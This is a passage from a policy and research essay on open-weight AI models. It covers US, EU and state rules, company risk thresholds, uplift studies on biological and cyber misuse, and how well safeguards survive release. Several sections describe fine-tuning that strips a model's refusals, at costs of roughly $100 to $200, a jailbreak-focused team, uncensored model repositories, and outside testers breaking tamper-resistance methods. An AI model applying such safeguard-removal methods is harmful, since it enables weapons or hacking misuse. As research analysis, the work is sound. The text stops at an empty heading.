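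Under the draft, officials would have to weigh the benefits of open development against the danger that an open model might be impossible to withdraw, and they could not make decisions automatically. Jason Green-Lowe, the group's director, stressed in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly. But the criteria for deployment permits included preventing use in places without adequate AI safety laws, tracing the system, and shutting it down if necessary. In *RTFB*, the blogger thezvi (2024), who supported much of the draft, concluded that an open model would fail five of the eight criteria. He thought any sensible rules for high-concern models would make publishing their weights illegal. He thought this followed from believing the models were dangerous, and that anyone who saw little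 danger should oppose the whole draft.

The promise of fair treatment would therefore have made little practical difference at the frontier. Any model close enough to the frontier fell into the high-concern tier, so a developer might have needed permission to publish a model with no known dangerous ability. Developers who released their models openly would still have faced strict liability under the draft, meaning they could owe damages without having been careless. A person who trained a model after the agency refused a permit could have gone to prison. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the draft an unconstitutional system of prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before publication. Whether that objection applies to weights depends on the First Amendment question that NTIA later left open.

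### What passed in Europe, California and New York

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. All developers of these models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. They must also supply technical documents to regulators and to companies that build on the model. The Act exempts open models from this documentation duty if their weights are public and their licence allows people to use, change and share them freely. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that figure because of its abilities, so the Act uses both compute and capability thresholds.

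Above the threshold, developers of open-weight models have the same duties as other developers. They must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help companies comply. *Beyond the Binary* explained that the code accounts for the difficulty of monitoring a model after its weights are published by putting more emphasis on safeguards before release and clear documentation for users. Mistral committed to the code, while Meta refused to sign it. Signatories promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall cannot remove copies on other people's computers.

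In September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the ban on risky releases and the shutdown requirement. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it identifies dangerous abilities and decides whether its precautions are adequate. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model before deploying it. Deployment includes letting others modify or copy a model, so publishing weights counts. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law addresses catastrophic risk, defined partly, in the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, as a material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

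SB 53 requires a company to state a threshold in its framework but lets the company choose where to set it. The framework must also cover how the company protects its unreleased weights from theft. To publish those weights, the company needs only to have followed its own framework and disclosed the required information.

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature's version would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The AI Alliance objected, as open-model developers had to SB 1047, that the bill held developers liable for uses they could not control and relied on an outdated measure of computation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025,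 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The act takes effect in January 2027 and will require companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

| Rule | Models covered | Main duties for a developer who publishes weights | Power to stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy draft (2024, never enacted) | High-concern models, by ability or closeness to the frontier | Obtain permits for training, weights and deployment | Yes, by refusing a permit |
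| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Test the model, including for modified copies, and pass audits | Yes, where an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains |
| EU AI Act | All general-purpose models, with stricter rules for systemic risk | Below the line, a copyright policy and data summary; above it, testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Yes, by order of the Commission |
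| SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each model | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Close to SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | No |

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counted three states with laws that require safety frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, described published frameworks as an emerging consensus and listed similar bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. Disclosure lets outsiders check whether companies keep their promises, but with open weights they may discover a broken promise only after the model is public.

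### Company thresholds

Because the state laws rely on company frameworks, the wording of those frameworks matters. Meta's, published in February 2025, starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as automated break-ins to well-protected corporate networks or the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. It then describes how each could happen and rates a model by how much it would contribute. A moderate-risk model would not significantly help an attacker, and Meta may release it with suitable precautions. A high-risk model would help significantly but not be enough to carry out the attack, and Meta would keep it inside the company until it had reduced the risk to moderate. A critical-risk model would "uniquely enable" the attack, and Meta would stop developing it.

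Meta's framework sets a capability threshold that could in principle stop the company from publishing weights. But the highest rating applies only to a model that uniquely enables an attack, so a model would not receive it if a competitor's model would do as well. *Beyond the Binary* noted that Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in 2025 without any public assessment against the framework, and that Meta had not promised one in the framework. Outsiders therefore could not tell how close the model was to the threshold.

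Anthropic's policy links each level of dangerous ability to a set of protections. In May 2025 the company activated its third level for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That level requires Anthropic to block such help and to protect the weights from theft by most attackers. Publishing the weights would defeat that protection, so the policy excluded open release for such a model. Anthropic does not publish its models' weights, so the policy is mainly an example of where a cautious company would set the threshold for others.

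Two months later, DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, outperformed Opus 4 on combined benchmarks, according to *Beyond the Binary*. Özcan and colleagues cited this to argue that one company may withhold a model on safety grounds while another publishes one just as capable. They partly acknowledged that general benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, which weakens the comparison. But nobody outside DeepSeek had comparable test results to show whether R1 was less dangerous.

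OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability, meaning one that could make existing routes to severe harm much easier. Monitoring and account bans do not work on downloaded weights, so the important question for an open model is whether an attacker could fine-tune it to reach "High". OpenAI examined this before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in August 2025. It delayed the release for more tests and fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks. It concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, open or closed.

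The test was sound in principle because it examined what an attacker could turn the model into. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel objected in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the basis for comparison kept changing and that no outsider supervised the test. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This is understandable for a company that fears losing customers, but it lets the least careful developer loosen the threshold for everyone.

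### Graded openness and the federal bills of 2026

*Beyond the Binary* proposed common standards to replace the thresholds that companies set for themselves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wanted government AI safety institutes to set the risk thresholds and testing methods. Most models would remain open, including those already public. If a frontier model exceeded the threshold but had clear scientific value, developers could share its weights only with verified researchers, as medical databases such as the UK Biobank do with patient data. Other users could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not give them its weights. They added that some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

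Graded access keeps more of the benefits than a choice between publishing and withholding, and it gives researchers better access than an ordinary API. In the tier where researchers receive copies of the weights, those copies could leak, as LLaMA's did, so the sandbox is safer for the most dangerous models. The Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action Senate AI Roadmap* proposed a different gradation, in which the law would require tests of advanced open-weight systems in secure environments suited to their level of risk. It also proposed making developers legally responsible for taking all reasonable measures against harmful retraining.

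Congress began the year with a milder proposal, a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the draft would have set one national standard for frontier developers based on transparency and accountability. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could override the three state frontier laws. Like those laws, a transparency-based standard would let developers decide whether to publish.

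By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- The FRONTIER Act would bring the development and deployment of frontier AI under federal oversight, according to the bill's text in the U.S. House of Representatives.
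- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

With a power to block models, officials could order a company to switch off a closed model months after its release, but they would have to block an open one before publication. Schiff's approval rule therefore suits open weights best, provided that "release" includes publishing them. The liability rule would burden open developers most if it covered copies that other people run, because the developer could not correct or stop those copies.

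Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would begin 18 months after enactment. Commenters gave NTIA differing estimates of how far open models trail closed ones. If the shorter estimates are right, an ability that first appeared in a closed model on the day the act passed would reach open-weight models before the evaluators started work.

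## Evidence on biological and cyber misuse

To decide whether to block a model, an official would need to know if publishing its weights makes a serious attack more likely. Researchers have used three kinds of measurement, which people in the dispute often treat as interchangeable. Capability tests record how well a model answers questions or completes exercises. Uplift studies compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Tests of marginal risk compare an open model, stripped of its safeguards, with what an attacker could already get from closed models and older open ones.

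In a hypothetical example, 5% of would-be attackers succeed with the internet alone, 7% with a closed model whose safeguards they must bypass, and 8% with an open model that has no safeguards. The open model's uplift over the internet alone is three percentage points, but publishing it adds only one point if attackers can already use the closed model. Most studies of people trying to plan or practise biological work measured uplift, and nearly all of them used closed models.

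### The influenza experiment of 2023

In October 2023, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, published *Will releasing the weights of future large language models...* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), a paper on whether open weights would let many more people obtain pandemic viruses. They asked 17 people, ranging from those with no biology training to graduate students in synthetic biology, to spend one to three hours finding out how someone could obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. They chose this virus because most people now have some immunity from its descendants, and estimated the chance that it would fail to spread today at about 95%.

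Participants posed as terrorists and typed openly malicious requests into two versions of the largest Llama 2 model. One was Meta's own chat version. The other, nicknamed "Spicy", was a copy that outside developers had fine-tuned to override its safety training and that the researchers had trained further on virology papers. The researchers used openly malicious requests because they wanted to imitate a future model with near-perfect safeguards, and Llama 2's safeguards were reliable only against blatant requests.

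Meta's version refused almost every time, while the Spicy version nearly always tried to help. All but one participant found Spicy much more useful. Nobody gathered enough information to obtain the virus, although one person came very close. The researchers then found that Spicy could supply every fact the participants had missed if the user asked the right question. In their own test, the model could take a user through the easiest route in about 30 minutes, provided the user recognised and ignored its mistakes. This condition matters a lot, because somebody who can spot the mistakes needs much less help. The actual participants lost considerable time to invented facts and references.

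Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to obtain pandemic viruses, "no matter how robustly safeguarded" the models were. They noted that removing Llama 2's safeguards had cost only about $200, and proposed laws that would make developers liable for large-scale misuse of published weights.

The experiment measured the effect of removing a model's refusals. It did not measure uplift, because every participant had both models and web search, and nobody tried the same task with a search engine alone.

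### The missing control group

The anonymous writer 1a3orn was already reviewing the evidence on open models and bioterrorism when this paper appeared. For *Propaganda or Science* (2023), 1a3orn followed up the citations on biological risk in the paper by Seger and colleagues, checking whether people could easily find the same information without a language model and whether a lack of information was really what stopped them from making a weapon. The main obstacle to an atomic bomb, for example, is getting the uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little.

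Some of the citations were to background papers, and others were to statements from OpenAI and Anthropic. 1a3orn thought Anthropic's statements were the best evidence cited, but the company had published its findings, which Amodei had also presented to the Senate, without the data. Of the two remaining papers, one was openly speculative. The other described an earlier experiment linked to SecureBio, in which three groups of students without advanced scientific training asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The experiment had no control group working without a chatbot. Other policy papers, including one from the Center for AI Safety, also cited it as evidence that chatbots would make bioterrorism easier.

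1a3orn found the same fault in the work of Gopal and colleagues, and suspected bias because Open Philanthropy had funded much of this research. The criticism of the design is correct, because without a control group the experiment could not show whether a chatbot was any better than a search engine. The suspicion of bias is harder to sustain, because Open Philanthropy also funded RAND, which later published the best-known finding that language models made no difference. 1a3orn had also described Seger and colleagues as arguing for a ban, but later accepted that the review should have paid more attention to their distinction between current and future models.

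One of the influenza paper's co-authors, replying in a personal capacity, agreed that a search-engine control would have made the work substantially more rigorous, and said the team had considered one and decided against it. The co-author also accepted that the paper did not show that existing open models significantly raised the risk from non-experts, but stood by its claim about future models. The co-author argued that a language model acts as a cheap expert tutor as well as a store of facts, so anyone who expected such tutors to speed up ordinary biology should expect them to help with weapons too. In *Public Weights?*, jefftk (2023), a SecureBio colleague, liked much of the paper but thought its intended message was unclear.

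In the exchange, the co-author explained that beginners in a laboratory mostly need answers to ordinary questions, such as how to check whether a step has worked. 1a3orn replied that a closed model will answer those questions too, because they don't reveal the user's purpose. If most of the useful help consists of answers to such questions, keeping weights private prevents little of it. Private weights would matter mainly for requests that the developer can recognise as dangerous, either individually or from a pattern in a user's account.

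### The controlled studies of early 2024

RAND and OpenAI both published studies with a control group in January 2024. In the RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), small teams planned a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Each team had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member, and judges then rated its plan for biological and operational feasibility on a nine-point scale.

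In RAND's study, teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than those without, AI CERTs reported. Teams using one model scored 0.12 points higher, and teams using the other scored 0.56 points lower. If the models had made no difference, chance would still produce an overall gap at least that large about 64% of the time. No team came up with a workable plan, according to DailyAI. The highest score went to a separate team that concentrated on getting around the models' safeguards, but with only one such team, it is unclear whether the score came from the model's help or the members' talent. The researchers acknowledged that their method was sensitive to the individuals involved, as quoted in *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a forum post that welcomed the study.

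OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger, more structured experiment with 100 participants. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each half, OpenAI randomly gave some people the internet and others the internet plus GPT-4. Everyone answered five written tasks, one for each stage from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. Experts scored each answer out of ten without knowing which group it came from.

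GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the model saved no time. OpenAI called the result "at most a mild uplift". It also warned that a study of 100 people could detect only very large effects. GPT-4 had no web browsing or other tools, OpenAI noted, and sessions lasted at most five hours, a limit that real attackers would not face.

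The experts' results are more relevant to open weights because OpenAI gave the experts a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. An open model would behave much the same way if someone trained away its refusals. This suggests that publishing GPT-4's weights in early 2024 might have helped trained biologists a little with planning. The students, who used the ordinary version, gained even less.

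Supporters of open release could reasonably cite both studies, but only for the models that the researchers tested. RAND claimed in its report's abstract that the language models of the time "did not measurably change the risk". The press release went further, saying that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought that both organisations might have overstated their results, because RAND had examined only how people write a plan and OpenAI only how they find information. Mouton himself said that models might yet close the gap in knowledge.

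### When models outscored experts

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test asks practical questions, such as what went wrong in an experiment, and the test-taker must pick every correct statement from a list. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model of 2025 outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialities. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any source except AI and their colleagues.

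This measures only a model's capability. It shows that a model can provide information that a search engine does not readily supply, which partly meets 1a3orn's demand for information that people cannot easily find elsewhere. Specialists wrote the questions in specialist vocabulary, and the results do not establish whether a beginner could ask the right question, understand the answer or carry it out in a lab.

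In 2025 RAND published Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, whose title contradicts RAND's press release of the year before. The paper is an expert opinion, whereas Mouton and colleagues had run an experiment on older models. Brent and McKelvey wanted better tests of whether a model can guide a user through the essential steps, and thought that broader interventions might also be needed.

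In May 2025, Anthropic decided to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, based partly on its own trials with beginners. According to Zhang and colleagues, those trials had shown a notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons. They also noted that earlier uplift studies had included as few as eight to ten people. Anthropic acted because it could not rule out a danger, a standard that requires less evidence than showing that the danger exists. Both the trials and the safeguards concerned a closed model, and the company did not need to establish what publishing the weights would have added.

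### Two trials with beginners

Two much larger uplift studies appeared in February 2026. Both used the closed models of mid-2025, and they gave very different answers.

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities, gave beginners eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten participants without scientific training alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming skills did long coding and design tasks either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had attempted.

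The models often did better alone than with a beginner's help, so the participants were not using the models' full capabilities. The study also had weaknesses. All participants knew whether they had AI, a few found some of the published questions online, and some had experience testing language models, which a typical attacker might lack.

Despite the closed models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. They were solving test problems, so their requests might have seemed less suspicious to the developers than a real attacker's. Still, when a closed model gives most people the information they ask for, publishing an equally capable model adds less risk than the uplift figure suggests.

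The other trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a real laboratory. It recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, they worked alone on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus that scientists use to carry genes. A random half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The other half had the internet without AI. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

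Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. People with AI did better at growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages of work that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from a small hindrance to a substantial benefit.

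Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. The organisers provided the laboratory and an inventory of materials, which made the work easier than an attacker's would be. On the other hand, participants could use AI only during sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

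The difference between the trials is directly relevant to 1a3orn's question about what really stops people. AI helped beginners enormously with on-screen tasks, where the obstacle is knowledge, but only a little or perhaps not at all with lab work, which also takes practised hands and an eye for when cells look unhealthy. Neither trial is a safe guide to the much stronger models of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case. But the trials did show that a high score on a virology test can go with very few finished experiments, which a forecast based only on test scores would have missed.

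### Tests of open models

The most direct evidence on the effects of publishing model weights comes from developers who tested their own open-weight models before release. The fullest published test is OpenAI's of gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected to the usual practice of reporting how often a released model refuses harmful requests, because attackers can alter the model.

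They therefore simulated an attack by a group with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly 0% without damaging its general ability. Next they used specially assembled data to train it to use a web browser on biology problems. They then compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

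The altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it was one point ahead. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model. On most of OpenAI's tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help to create known threats. By then, OpenAI had begun to treat one closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

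OpenAI's study of gpt-oss measured marginal risk, though with test scores rather than attacks. Its main gap is that OpenAI did not fine-tune the Chinese models it used for comparison in the same way, so their worst-case ability is probably higher than the results show. If so, gpt-oss added less risk than it appears to, and the open models that were already available are more worrying. The researchers also had little specialist training data, and most of their tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. They judged the added risk small and warned that the results were noisy.

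They also warned that small increases in risk can add up across releases, which is safety advocates' objection to the marginal-risk test. Later comparisons show how this could happen. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that its open-weight model performed at or below the level of gpt-oss, Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder on chemical and biological tests, and concluded that publishing it was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. That conclusion follows from the evidence, but OpenAI had justified releasing gpt-oss by comparing it with earlier open models, and gpt-oss had then become part of the standard for judging another model.

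The newest assessment here, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), describes an open-weight model with about 501 billion weights that was among the highest scorers on the Virology Capabilities Test. In the company's safety tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. The refusal rate is of little use for judging the risk from attackers, for the reason Wallace and colleagues gave. The virology score is more useful because fine-tuning away the refusals need not reduce the model's knowledge. However, the score measures capability, and given the results of the laboratory trial, it should not be read as a measure of how many people could make a weapon. Reflection AI also assessed Beam for biological, chemical and hacking risks and brought in outside testers before release.

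The table sorts the biological evidence by what each piece compared.

| Evidence | Model | Compared with | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues | Open | The same model with its safeguards | Effect of removing safeguards |
| Mouton and colleagues | Two language models | Internet only | Uplift in planning |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 study | Closed | Internet only | Uplift in finding information |
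| Virology Capabilities Test | Closed and open | Human experts | Capability |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mainly closed | Internet only | Uplift on a computer |
| Hong and colleagues | Closed | Internet only | Uplift in a laboratory |
| Wallace and colleagues | Open, after fine-tuning for harm | Closed and open models | Marginal risk, in test scores |
| Meta | Open | Other open models | Marginal risk, in test scores |
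| Reflection AI, virology score | Open | Other models | Capability |

No study in the table compared what people achieved in two groups, one using an unrestricted open model and the other using a closed model with its safeguards on. That experiment is needed to address the dispute. It would be feasible with the methods that Hong and colleagues used, but a clear answer would require more participants or easier tasks.

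### Hacking

Hacking tests measure the real danger more directly than biology tests do. A model that breaks into a practice network has carried out the attack itself, but when a model answers a virology question, someone still has to do the laboratory work. The lack of hands-on skill that held back the beginners in the laboratory trial therefore matters much less in hacking.

Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss to hack, using 264 exercises from security competitions in which a player breaks into a program or website to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, by no more than chance could explain, and stayed below o3's. In simulated company networks, which require a long chain of steps, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. The researchers estimated that the altered model would need about 367 attempts at each professional-level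 exercise to solve three-quarters of them.

The reasons gpt-oss failed at hacking tasks are more useful than its scores. It gave up on good ideas too early, wasted time on slow commands and misread the output of its tools. These weaknesses would affect any long task and had little to do with knowledge of security, so better general-purpose agents should become better hackers even if their developers never train them to attack anything. The leap in hacking ability that AISI found in the closed models of April 2026 fits that expectation. The gpt-oss results were sound evidence about one model in August 2025, but they are no longer a guide to what a new open model can do.

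AISI measured the capabilities of closed models. Whether publishing model weights adds to the danger depends on how soon open models reach the same level and how much misuse the closed services' monitoring prevents in the meantime. OpenAI caught state-backed hackers using its service, which is some evidence that monitoring helps. There is no comparable public record of a developer stopping a biological attack in progress.

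The number of attempts matters here too. Wallace and colleagues pointed out that hundreds of attempts against a live system would risk setting off alarms. However, an attacker with enough money could search published source code for flaws in private for as long as necessary. The code's maintainers can run the same search. With a downloaded model, a company can do this privately, without waiting for an outside firm to decide whether its request for a working attack is legitimate. This is the best argument for open models in security, and it explains why the same ability can help attackers and defenders more evenly in software than in biology.

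Whether an open model that can find software flaws helps attackers or defenders more depends on how quickly the flaws are fixed. An attacker can use a flaw at once, while a defender has to write and test a patch, which customers then have to install. A large online service can do all of this in hours, so a capable open model may well leave it safer. Owners of old routers, hospital equipment and factory controllers may take years to install a patch, or never do so, and a model that finds flaws quickly in these devices mostly helps attackers.

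## Whether safeguards can survive release

Most of the risk in publishing a model's weights comes from what people can do to the model afterwards. Studies since 2023 have consistently found that removing a published model's trained refusals is cheap, and many people now do it. By early March 2026, they had posted 12,360 repositories (download pages) connected with the removal of safeguards on Hugging Face, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). Of these, 3,471 held newly altered models, 8,164 held compressed copies that run on ordinary computers, 547 held blends of altered models with others, and 178 held training data.

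These figures measure how common the practice is, but not the harm it does. About 41% of the entries had only 3 to 8 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models have. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used such models. It classified 411 as explicitly malicious, and the others could serve good or bad purposes.

### Filtering the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of its training. Later teaching it to refuse certain requests changes its behaviour but leaves most of that knowledge in place, so a little more training can restore the original behaviour.

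Developers can filter dangerous texts out of the training data before pretraining, so the model never learns what they contain. Tse and colleagues reasoned that nobody can reactivate an ability that a model never had. But someone can still teach the model that ability, so the value of filtering depends on how much work that takes.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied whether safeguards on biological knowledge can survive release. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, included Stella Biderman, who had defended open release. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Some models were trained on unfiltered data. For others, a program flagged each document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about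 8% of the pretraining collection. In the last stage of training, a gentler filter kept flagged documents that a small language model judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

The team tested the models on harmless questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so the team discarded questions that a model could guess from the options alone. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Filtering caused no measurable loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

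The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted through all 10,000 steps (a step is one small adjustment of the weights), more than ten times as long as models protected only after training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text also quickly undid the protections added after training, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats. A company adapting an open model to its own work could therefore accidentally remove a safeguard added after training, but probably not one created by filtering the training data.

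Ten thousand steps cost little to run. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip. A successful attack would have cost more, but many people could afford many times that amount. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, acknowledged that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars, and that nobody knows whether finding suitable training text would be a serious obstacle.

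Filtering also failed to stop a model from using dangerous material that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. They argued that if a search tool can find such a passage, a person can too, so the model adds little. That is true of plain facts, but a model that can explain a research paper to a beginner and answer follow-up questions does more than a search engine. The influenza paper's co-author had worried about this kind of help. A method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped the filtered models from using the passages. No defence held against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

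People now often quote the tenfold improvement, but it comes from one experiment on models much smaller than those at the frontier. Casper (2025) cited it in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites it in the case for safer open-weight models. Casper and colleagues noted that OpenAI had little success with the filtering it tried on gpt-oss. Developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to say why.

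Some evidence comes from outside language models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving viral proteins out of the training data made models worse at predicting viral proteins but no worse at predicting others. The models ranged from 35 million to 3 billion weights, and the gap was wider in larger ones. However, Evo was quickly retrained on human viruses, which suggests that the effects of filtering may not last.

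### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model hard to retrain. In one approach, developers fine-tune the model on harmful material as an attacker would, see how much it learns, and adjust the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In another, they disrupt the model's internal handling of a dangerous subject so that an attacker has little to build on.

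The results have been poor. Casper and colleagues found that inventors of these methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but that outside testers usually break them within several hundred training steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues instead mixed false information about biological threats into the last stage of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspected that the biology-like text had taught the models to guess better.

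Casper and colleagues suggested that such methods might last longer if developers applied them during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi tested this idea in *DETER*, published in November 2026, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical fifth of a text collection and trained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on a sample of the removed text, which made the model worse at predicting it. The table shows how much medical text, in millions of tokens, each model then needed to train on to predict medical papers as well as a model trained on the full collection.

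| Weights in the model | Filtering whole documents | Filtering individual words | Filtering, then unlearning after training | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, undoing the protection took about 20 times as much effort with suppression as with filtering alone. General ability fell slightly but unevenly. On the scale Glarou and Jaggi used, the largest model's error was higher than that of a model trained on everything by 4.09 on medical questions, 0.59 on biology and 0.16 on general subjects. Using the method to suppress knowledge of dangerous virology would probably also weaken knowledge of ordinary virology somewhat.

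The protection grew with model size, which is encouraging because most safeguards have to work on larger models than their inventors tested. It is still weak in absolute terms, since two million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's training text. In a longer attack, the suppressed models also lost their advantage over word-by-word filtering on medical questions, though they kept it on medical papers.

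The filtered models in this study lost their resistance after about 100,000 tokens, while those in *Deep Ignorance* resisted through 305 million. The difference is probably due largely to what each study measured. Learning to predict the wording of medical papers is easier than learning to answer hard questions about biological threats, and medicine overlaps with much of the text that remained after filtering. Neither number can be applied to another subject or model, so a developer who wants to rely on filtering has to test it by attacking its own model.

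### Kimi K3.1 Pro

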